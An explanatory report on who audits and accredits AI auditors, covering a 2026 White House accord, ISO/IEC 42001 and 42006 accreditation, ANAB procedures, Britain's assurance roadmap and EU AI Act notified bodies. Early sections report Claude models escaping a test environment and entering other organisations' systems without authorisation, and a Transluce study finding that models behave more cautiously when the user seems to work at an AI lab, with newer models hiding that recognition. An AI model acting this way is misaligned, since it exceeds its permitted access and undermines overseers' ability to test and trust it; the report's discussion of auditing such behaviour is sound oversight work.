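# Who certifies the certifiers of AI systems, and can supply keep pace

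## What AI auditors do and who is meant to check them

An AI auditor is a person or organisation that checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. The work ranges from routine inspections of how a firm manages its software to examinations of the few companies that build the most capable models. On 3 December 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December. They were carrying out a voluntary accord signed with President Trump on 29 September, which does not settle who is qualified to be an auditor.

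### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has one page of text and one page of signatures. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term on the day of the signing. The accord followed several awkward disclosures. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

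Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, should build four layers of control. The first is the company's own controls, which monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (accord quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*). The second is an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether anyone fixes the problems they reveal. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people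 running the controls, the internal team and the external assessor, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

AI auditing resembles the system for checking a listed company's accounts, with controls, internal audit, external audit and an audit committee. Internal teams know the systems and how the company built them, while outsiders bring independent methods, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work and cannot replace it. That view suits its members, but it is hard to dispute, since an outside auditor usually has to start from what the company's own monitoring has recorded. *How frontier AI companies could implement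 an internal audit function* (2025) finds that internal audit has had comparatively little attention next to external evaluations and published safety frameworks. Companies still have to decide, for example, how far internal auditors should look beyond the models to the systems around them and to the way the company governs itself.

The accord set no deadlines. They were set on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim"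 to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for auditors to complete any of their work.

The order of these dates is odd, because an audit needs criteria and the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards. Those standards will be the companies' own internal ones. Until then, each auditor will presumably work to whatever terms it can agree with its client.

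The auditor's purpose is also somewhat unclear. In the accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. In the White House's December statement, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Checking controls relies largely on records, interviews and samples, while monitoring a model's safety means testing the model, probably repeatedly, and requires different people. The companies could meet the deadline by buying either service or some of both.

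None of this is law, though the accord's text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". Reception outside the companies was mixed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had already promised them. It also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who says the only remedies are legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

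The most specific criticism comes from Avani Desai (2026), who objects in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, that the accord calls for independent assessment without defining who may carry it out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. She gives the example of an evaluator that runs tests within a narrow scope and reports favourably. Its objectivity is in doubt if it also helped to design the controls, and customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system when the scope left out the major risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, published methods and independent review of their work, with accreditation "where appropriate".

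Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm would benefit from the rules she recommends. But news accounts of the accord's text support her reading, because they describe the auditor only as independent and external. Robert Seamans, a management professor at New York University, raised similar concerns in 2023, when an earlier set of voluntary White House commitments included outside security testing of AI systems before release. He asked which outside parties would do the testing, whether the government would "certify" them, what criteria they would use and how long it would take. The accord, reached three years later, does not answer any of these four questions.

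### Audit, certification and accreditation

Older industries have a standard way of dealing with Seamans's question about certifying the testers. Car makers, for example, want to know that a brake pad factory controls its quality properly, but they cannot all send inspectors, so the factory hires a certification body. This company's auditors visit the site, read the records, watch the production line and question the staff, comparing what they find with a published standard. That check is the *audit*. If the factory meets the standard, the certification body issues a written statement confirming this, which is the *certification*.

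The car makers have never heard of the certification body and worry that it passes everyone who pays. So an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, examines the certification body. It checks whether the certifier's auditors know their trade and follow proper procedures, and whether the firm stays impartial, which includes not advising the clients it certifies. It does not inspect the brake pads. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that a certifier has passed this examination. *Assurance* is the whole activity of checking something and telling others the result, and AI assurance applies this to AI systems and the companies that make them. Much of it ends in a report rather than a certificate, as when a laboratory tests a model for dangerous abilities and writes up the results.

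Parts of this chain already exist for AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, and its companion, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that certify organisations against it. California and Illinois have begun to legislate on AI auditors. The White House accord includes a company and an auditor but no accreditor.

### What a pass shows

"Audited" and "certified" can refer to four quite different things, and a reader who mixes them up will trust some certificates far too much.

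The most common AI certificate of the brake-pad kind covers an organisation's management system, meaning how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. A pass shows that the organisation had these processes and, on the evidence the auditors sampled, followed them. It doesn't certify any particular product, so a company with a certificate for managing AI can still release a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, just as a factory with an orderly quality system can still make a poor brake pad. The certificate does give some reason to think that the company will notice and respond when that happens.

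In product certification, an assessor checks the system itself, such as one that screens job applicants, against technical requirements. A pass shows that the tested version met those requirements under the test conditions. It doesn't show how the product will perform in other uses, and it goes out of date quickly because the supplier may replace the underlying model a few months later. Some schemes try to keep up with such changes. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a start-up. It combines SOC 2, an established type of accountants' report on a service company's controls, with a certificate called AIUC-1, which is based on quarterly technical tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The package therefore covers both the company and its product, and a buyer needs to know which part supports which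 claim.

Individual auditors can also hold certificates, which show that they once met a standard of knowledge, usually in an examination. The certificates don't show whether an auditor examined a given client thoroughly or was free to report the findings. This gap is wider than usual in AI because the work spans several fields. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Desai thinks neither background automatically equips someone to assess every part of an AI system. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, goes further. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that any role without one goes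 unaudited. If he is right, one person's certificate cannot show that an audit was competent.

That leaves the safety claims of frontier developers, which are the subject of the White House accord. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how such checks should work, defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information. Besides the products on sale, they should examine the models a company uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. A model that never reaches customers can still escape from a test environment, as the 2026 incidents showed.

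The proposal grades such audits by four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. The levels are meant to make clear what a given audit can and cannot establish. AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

A pass at this level would show that a developer's claims held up when outsiders with a stated degree of access checked them. It would not show that the model is safe. Nor would it currently amount to certification in the strict sense because, as Krywko reports, no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier company involves. Testing a model is also harder than testing a brake pad because the model may respond differently depending on who appears to be using it. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models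 the same tasks while varying the identity of the user. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer models no longer do so, which makes the shift harder to detect.

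Auditors are also recognisable, so a model may behave somewhat better with them than with the public. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not persuaded that people should review a random selection of a model's interactions, because this will not reveal a new problem before it happens. Both objections seem sound, which suggests that a frontier audit needs both staged tests and records of ordinary use, and that neither will be conclusive.

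### Who the auditors are

Four main kinds of organisation offer these services. Accounting and certification firms such as Schellman have long experience examining controls and records. Specialist non-profits such as Transluce study how models behave and develop methods for testing them. Start-ups such as AIUC sell standards and tests designed for AI from the start. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test advanced models.

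How much weight an AI auditor's findings deserve depends first on who vouches for the auditor. Accreditation bodies vouch for the firms that certify management systems, but no equivalent body exists for frontier AI auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists credible oversight of auditors first among the field's remaining needs.

Next on that list is rapid growth in the number of auditors. It is unclear whether there are enough competent people for the work that governments, customers and now the White House accord require. Six large companies looking for frontier auditors in the same month will have few to choose from, and if Chiodo is right that an audit team should match the development team role for role, each engagement needs many kinds of specialist.

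Independence is another concern because, under the accord, companies hire their own examiners. Closer access may also weaken independence. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, who thinks auditors need access to people above all, also fears that auditors who work inside a company will befriend the staff and find them harder to criticise.

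## How standards bodies accredit AI certifiers

AI certification closely resembles the certification of a brake pad factory when it covers only how a company manages its AI. The company sets up a management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The certification body that audits this system follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of all kinds of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which adds rules for AI. An accreditation body, which follows ISO/IEC 17011, accredits the certification body. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another and agree to recognise each other's accreditations.

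Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has run this agreement since 1 January 2026, with 156 accreditation bodies among its first members. It replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which looked after certifiers, and ILAC, which looked after laboratories. The two decided to merge in 2019, according to ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* describes one committee for certification, one that oversees ISO/IEC 17011 and one for the recognition agreement. Buyers will keep seeing the IAF's name for a while, because its mark should stay valid until at least January 2029, as ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* explains.

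Evaluators from one accreditation body can review another's work. Under ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021), they may read ANAB's confidential files on certifiers after signing a non-disclosure agreement. But they come from organisations of the same kind, so the last level of oversight is peer review.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006 supplements the general standard for certifiers, according to ISO (2025). The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, lists the clauses of both standards in a table. Beside each clause, the applicant writes which of its own procedures covers the point, and NABCB's assessors record whether it complies and add comments.

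Many of the AI clauses concern the auditors' competence. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training that covers AI management audits, and must have completed ten audit days or three full management system audits in the past five years. No auditor has to know every branch of AI, but the team as a whole must cover the client's technology, such as image recognition or language processing, and how the client uses it. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system.

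An auditor with only one year of AI experience can judge whether a firm assesses its risks and acts on them, but could probably not tell whether a test of a model's dangerous abilities was any good. Team leaders would normally need to have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information security audits are enough for up to two years after the year of publication, which presumably means until the end of 2027. Some such rule was hard to avoid, since the first AI auditors had to come from other fields, but it means that the leader of an AI audit today may have gained their audit experience in information security.

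Certifiers also set much of the detail themselves. ISO/IEC 42006 lists the subjects in which a certifier must define the knowledge its staff need, but lets the certifier decide how deep that knowledge must be. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) does not divide accreditation by industry. A certifier accredited by NABCB can therefore audit both hospitals and banks, and the assessors must confirm that it knows who is competent to audit each.

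To keep certifiers impartial, ISO/IEC 17021-1 already bars them from selling management system consultancy. According to NABCB's checklist, the AI standard extends the ban to advice on information security, data protection and risk management for clients that the certifier audits against ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. It may teach public courses if the content is generic, and it may point out a weakness during an audit if it doesn't recommend a particular fix. Someone who has advised a client should normally wait at least two years before auditing it. Certifiers may hire individual outside auditors but may not outsource the audits to another firm.

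Two further provisions would matter if a frontier developer applied for certification. Before the audit, the client must declare any relevant information it won't show the certifier, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit adequately without this material, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. The certifier must also carry insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could be expensive for anyone certifying a very large AI company.

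### How long an audit lasts

ISO/IEC 42006 also sets a baseline for audit length, based on how many people are involved in the client's AI work and on the client's role. An AI "producer" is responsible for the whole life of a system, from design to deployment. Audits of developers, providers and users require fewer days than audits of a producer, and a client with several roles needs more. The figures below are auditor days for a first certification, selected from *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by the certifier Sensiba.

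| People involved in AI | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

An imaginary firm of 200 employees makes software for screening job applicants. It has 35 engineers and product managers who work on AI full time. Another 20 people in IT, security and compliance spend half their time on it, which counts as ten, and contractors add the equivalent of five. The total is 50, so the baseline for a producer is ten auditor days. If the firm also screens its own applicants with the software, it has more than one role and needs 13 auditor days, or six and a half days each for a team of two. A firm of the same headcount that only bought the software would need seven auditor days.

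The certifier then adjusts the baseline for the client's circumstances. The contents list of the standard's final draft (ISO, 2025) includes sections on adjustment factors, remote auditing and the time needed for later audits that monitor or renew a certificate. The certifier may divide the days among its auditors but may not reduce the total by doing so. Checking how the client has corrected its faults takes extra time.

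Headcount is a sensible measure of how much auditors have to read and how many people they have to interview, but a poor measure of how much harm a system could do. An audit of ten people who build a very capable model starts at five auditor days, whereas an audit of 150 people who build a harmless one starts at 13. The adjustments may correct some of this. Clients also have an incentive to undercount their staff, because more days cost more money, and Sensiba lists leaving out support teams and outside contractors among the common mistakes.

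### One certifier's path through accreditation

ControlCase Assessments, a firm in Virginia, applied to ANAB on 31 March 2025 for accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. In late September 2026 it was still on ANAB's public list of applicants, along with ARES International Certification of Taiwan, CBIZ Security & Compliance and TÜV SÜD America. The list doesn't include reasons for the wait. ANAB may drop an application that hasn't succeeded within a year, but it has evidently chosen to keep ControlCase's open.

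The 2021 edition of ANAB's manual, since revised, sets out how a certifier applies. The certifier first shows that it meets several main requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and pays a nonrefundable fee. It then applies for a particular standard. ANAB checks that it has assessors who know the subject and publishes the application for 30 days of public comment. An assessor reads the certifier's procedures and asks for corrections.

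The assessors then conduct the office assessment, in person or remotely, to check whether the office follows its written procedures. By then, the certifier must have audited itself and taken at least one client from application to a draft certificate, although it may not yet issue that certificate under ANAB's name.

For the witnessed audit, ANAB sends one assessor for each of the certifier's auditors to watch them examine a real client. Before a first accreditation, the assessors watch both the preliminary review and the full audit. They may only observe, so if an auditor fails to open an important file, the assessor can raise it with the audit team afterwards but cannot take over and examine it. ANAB schedules assessments about four months ahead, so it probably sees most certifiers at their best. Even so, witnessing is the strongest part of the process, because poor questions are harder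 to hide than poor paperwork. A client that refuses to let ANAB watch loses the accreditation symbol on its certificate, or the certificate itself.

The assessors make a recommendation, and a subcommittee of ANAB's accreditation committee decides. An accreditation lasts up to five years. ANAB returns to the certifier's office about six months after the first accreditation and then normally every year. It also generally observes at least one of the certifier's audits a year for each standard. The certifier issues its clients three-year certificates, and conducts a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full recertification audit in the third.

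When ANAB finds a fault serious enough to cast doubt on a certifier's certificates, the certifier normally has 30 days to explain the cause and submit a plan to fix it, and 60 days to show that it has done so. If it misses the first deadline, ANAB suspends it immediately. In other cases, a panel of three committee members hears both sides, usually for half an hour each, and decides whether to suspend. A suspended certifier may not issue new accredited certificates but must keep auditing its existing clients. Suspension normally lasts no more than six months.

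ANAB withdraws a certifier's accreditation only as a last resort. The certifier must then give ANAB a list of the affected clients within five days, notify those clients within 15 days and make every reasonable effort to withdraw their accredited certificates within 90 days. The clients can move to another certifier. If ANAB has reliable evidence of fraud, it also alerts accreditation bodies in other countries through the international body.

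### How many certifiers hold accreditation

Each accreditation body keeps its own register, so a worldwide count of accredited certifiers requires combining the registers and removing duplicates. BSI, the British standards and certification company, would appear at least three times because it has held accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditor RvA since March 2026. BSI (2026) says it was the first to obtain all three.

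UKAS announced that it gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI. LRQA has since reported its own, and Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported one for ISOQAR in March. ANAB has accredited at least four certifiers: BSI, DEKRA, DQS, and Perry Johnson Registrars. DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) dates its accreditation to November 2025, and DQS (2026) dates its own to February 2026. The Italian accreditor, Accredia, has accredited Bureau Veritas, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, had accredited four certifiers by September 2026, according to Lagonsin's *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026).

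These announcements name eight certifiers, which is a minimum for the worldwide total. In 2025 UKAS alone had seven certifiers close to finishing its pilot and 12 more working through their applications. It has since closed the pilot and now handles applications as routine work, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. If most of those 19 were accredited, the worldwide total is probably a few dozen.

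Some early accreditations came before the rules were final. IAF (2025) reported that Canada's accreditor, the SCC, used a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit its first certifier, then started moving that certifier to the published version. NABCB's criteria also allowed certifiers to use the draft until the final version came out. This started the market sooner but left some uncertainty about how closely the earliest audits resembled later ones.

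ANAB records show that DNV, a large certifier, withdrew its application for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in November 2024, nine months after applying, and that Ernst & Young CertifyPoint gave up its entire ANAB accreditation in February 2026. Both withdrawals were voluntary, and neither shows that the firm has left the AI market, since it may hold accreditation from another body.

### Accredited certificates for individual auditors

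Another standard, ISO/IEC 17024, covers organisations that certify people. Under it, the accreditation body assesses the organisation that runs the certification scheme but not the auditors it certifies.

UKAS extended PECB's accreditation on 18 August 2026 to two certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, one for lead auditors and one for lead implementers, who set up the management systems that auditors check. PECB (2026) says it is the first certification body that UKAS has accredited for this work. ANAB has accredited TRECCERT's lead auditor and lead implementer certificates, and TRECCERT likewise says it is the first body that ANAB has accredited for this work. PECB's accreditation refers to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024. ISO has since published a 2026 edition, as ANAB reported, so schemes like these will presumably have to adapt.

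An accredited personal certificate gives an employer some assurance that an auditor's qualification is sound. But under the standards in NABCB's checklist, the certification body must still keep records of each auditor's training and experience, and have a competent evaluator watch new auditors at work before relying on them.

### Why Britain chose to certify people first

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three methods the government could promote across the UK's AI assurance market, where most services are not ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The methods are certifying the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. The roadmap concludes that certifying or registering people has the most potential in the near term.

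It reached this view largely because the market was too young for the alternatives. Process certification would give a quality mark to a method, such as a test for bias. That could make services more consistent and help British firms sell abroad. But the methods are still changing, and a certificate might suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. Certification is also complicated because firms often combine several methods for one client. Certified methods are harder to update, and certifying them may be slow and expensive. The government pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

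Accrediting firms would give customers an easy way to find competent suppliers, since UKAS already runs a public search service. However, writing one set of requirements for firms that do such different things is difficult. The government thought accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible form in the near term, but few standards existed to support anything broader.

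Professional certification also needs a lot of groundwork. The government planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of what information auditors need from clients. A certification or registration scheme could follow, possibly starting with AI auditors because auditing is comparatively mature. The government thought it was too early to set up a regulated profession, and people who wanted to become AI auditors had no clear route into the work.

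The choice is reasonable, but it was made partly by ruling out the alternatives. A qualified auditor may still work for a firm that cuts the audit short or softens the report, and only a check on the firm would catch this. The case against accreditation has also weakened a little. When the roadmap came out, UKAS was still running its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001, and no organisation with UKAS accreditation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. The pilot has since ended, and PECB's certificates have begun to fill the other gap. The government's objection still seems sound for firms that test models rather than management systems.

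### Limits of the chain, and the standards bodies' replies

No level of this chain checks how a model behaves. According to NABCB's checklist, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must include a statement that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A note in the general standard states that a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance. An AI company could arguably satisfy the wording of the White House accord by hiring an accredited certifier, but the public would learn only that the company had orderly processes.

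Standards bodies reply that management certification is one component among several. ISO says that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of wider schemes that certify AI products. The UK government has noted that BSI already sells a separate service that tests algorithms and datasets. Auditors are also supposed to establish whether the management system is effective and has met its objectives, not just whether the documents exist. This is a fair answer for ordinary products, but a weaker one for frontier developers, because nobody has yet agreed what a rigorous audit of them involves.

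A second weakness is that certifiers can sell certificates without any accreditation. ANAB's manual treats this as a normal stage for certifiers and explains how clients can later exchange unaccredited certificates for accredited ones. BSI (2025) made this problem its main argument for ISO/IEC 42006, warning of a "wild west" of unchecked providers whose assessments might differ radically in quality. It also argued that qualified auditors are scarce and that many firms offering AI assurance in Britain also develop AI, which casts doubt on their independence.

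BSI has an interest here because it sells the standard, convened the British experts who helped write it, and earns money by certifying companies. Its warning is still plausible, because the British government separately found that the quality of AI assurance services was unclear. BSI's survey is weaker evidence. In it, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. This shows demand for outside checks, but not that buyers can tell an accredited check from any other.

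For now, anyone who wants to know whether an AI certifier is accredited has to look it up. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* states that ANAB has no affiliation with an organisation called AQAI, and advises readers to confirm any claim of accreditation in ANAB's directory. This works for a careful purchasing department, but a member of the public who sees "ISO 42001 certified" on a website is unlikely to check.

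Accreditation bodies also depend on fees from the certifiers they judge. At ANAB, a certifier pays for its application, its assessments and any prolonged review of its corrections. If the panel that hears its suspension case meets in person, the certifier pays for the panel's travel too. An invoice left unpaid for 90 days can lead to suspension. An accreditor loses a customer when it withdraws a certifier's accreditation, and a certifier that finds one accreditor too strict may be able to apply to another.

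Accreditors point to their procedures in their defence. ANAB charges unsuccessful applicants the same fees as successful ones, so it doesn't lose money by rejecting an initial application. Its assessors must be free of conflicts of interest, a committee makes the decisions, and accreditors from other countries review the work. These safeguards are useful but weaker once a certifier has become a long-standing source of income.

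ANAB lists seven suspensions of management system certifiers between October 2022 and October 2025. Six were voluntary and one was for financial reasons, so the list shows no finding of bad auditing, although a certifier in difficulty may ask for suspension before ANAB imposes it. UKAS has been more forceful, at least across all the kinds of organisation it accredits. UKAS's *Sanctions* lists 19 organisations on which it imposed total suspensions between April and June 2026, two of which were certification bodies.

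## How the European Union authorises AI assessors

The ISO chain is voluntary, so a company can sell its products without a certificate. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people by their faces or rank job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually its developer) must show that the system meets legal requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The Act calls this conformity assessment. For some systems, the provider needs a certificate from a notified body, an assessor that a member state has authorised.

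The requirements do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

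### From application to withdrawal

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority of its own EU country. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the procedure. The applicant describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to understand. It includes an accreditation certificate if it has one, and otherwise sends documents to prove that it meets the Act's requirements.

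The 2026 amendments added a list of codes that define what each body may assess. Some codes refer to existing product laws, and three refer to kinds of biometric system. Others describe the technology, from expert systems to generative AI, and a catch-all code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. A body that wanted to assess face recognition cameras would presumably need both the code for remote biometric identification and the code for systems that process images and video.

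The applicant must meet the requirements in the European Commission's *Article 31*. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Neither the organisation nor its top managers and assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although they may use assessed systems that they need for their own operations. They also may not do consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The article does not prohibit a provider from paying the body that assesses it.

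The competence requirements are looser. A notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant AI systems and data. It may subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it takes full responsibility for the results and must know enough to judge them. Article 31 sets no minimum number of staff and, unlike ISO/IEC 42006, no minimum years of experience. How strict the requirements are in practice will depend largely on each national authority. Because a notified body can work for clients across the EU, applicants could in principle set up in a country where the authority is lenient.

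As a partial safeguard, a national authority that is satisfied with an applicant notifies the Commission and the other member states, who can object. They have two weeks if the applicant is accredited and two months if it relied on other documents. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the authorisation is justified. If no one objects, the applicant can start work, and the Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list.

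The national authority must investigate if it has good reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements or is neglecting its duties. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the body then has ten days to tell its clients. The authority also reviews the certificates the body has issued and orders the body to suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted. After a withdrawal, the remaining certificates can stay valid for nine months if the client's national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The second condition could be hard to meet if there are few notified bodies.

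The Commission can investigate a notified body's competence itself. If it finds the body unfit and the member state does not act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation. The EU system therefore has a public authority with legal powers above the national authorities, whereas the ISO chain ends in peer review. It is unclear how readily the Commission would use those powers against a member state's wishes.

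### Which systems need an outside assessor

Most high-risk systems do not need a notified body. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, and under the European Commission's *Article 43* providers assess their own systems in seven of them: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In the eighth, biometrics, whether a provider needs a notified body depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has formally recognised. A provider who follows these standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

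| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven non-biometric areas | The provider |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices or lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires |

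The imaginary firm that makes software for screening job applicants follows Annex VI, the procedure for internal control, because recruitment falls under employment. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the legal requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. If these checks are satisfied, the firm signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. No outsider has examined the software at this point. A national market surveillance authority may do so later, perhaps after a complaint, but a rejected applicant will rarely know that the software was at fault.

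A second imaginary firm sells cameras that pick out banned supporters from the crowd at a football stadium. This is remote biometric identification. If the harmonised standards are ready and the firm has applied all of them, it may assess itself too. Otherwise, it must choose a notified body and follow Annex VII. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the notified body first decides whether the firm's quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then studies the technical documentation and can examine the firm's training and testing data. It can ask for more tests, or run its own if the firm's are unconvincing. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model.

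A certificate for the cameras lasts up to four years, compared with up to five for AI in regulated products, and the notified body carries out periodic audits while it is valid. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the firm sold to the police instead of a stadium, it could not choose its assessor, because a market surveillance authority would act as the notified body.

AI in a regulated product generally follows that product's assessment procedure. Software that helps diagnose cancer from scans is a medical device, so it usually needs a notified body already, and the same body should check the AI requirements as part of that assessment. The 2026 amendments clarify that if a product's own law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards, they don't need an outside assessment merely because the product contains AI. The amendments also moved machinery from this part of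 the AI Act to the machinery safety law.

All this keeps demand for notified bodies low. Once the biometric standards are available, nearly all compulsory outside assessments will cover products that needed an assessor anyway. Systems on the market before the new dates are also exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Act's drafters defended self-assessment by saying that professional certifiers had little experience of AI, and described the limited role for outsiders as suitable for an initial phase. The Commission can extend the notified body procedure to the other seven areas without new legislation, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have "adequate capacities and resources". Considering capacity is sensible, since a compulsory check that nobody can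 perform would block sales. However, few firms will train assessors of recruitment software until the law requires outside assessment, and the resulting shortage may keep the Commission from introducing that requirement.

The 2026 amendments change how frontier developers get some of their systems assessed. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model applies to the Commission if the system needs an outside assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the company pays that body directly. The company can apparently no longer choose its assessor. The rule excludes products with their own safety laws, so in practice it covers little beyond biometrics.

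### How many bodies have been designated

The number of bodies designated under the AI Act is probably zero or close to it. In comments on the amendments shortly before they became law, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, said that designation could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts. It said this might happen in early 2027 if they moved quickly, and complained that almost two years had passed "largely unused". Some member states were also late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

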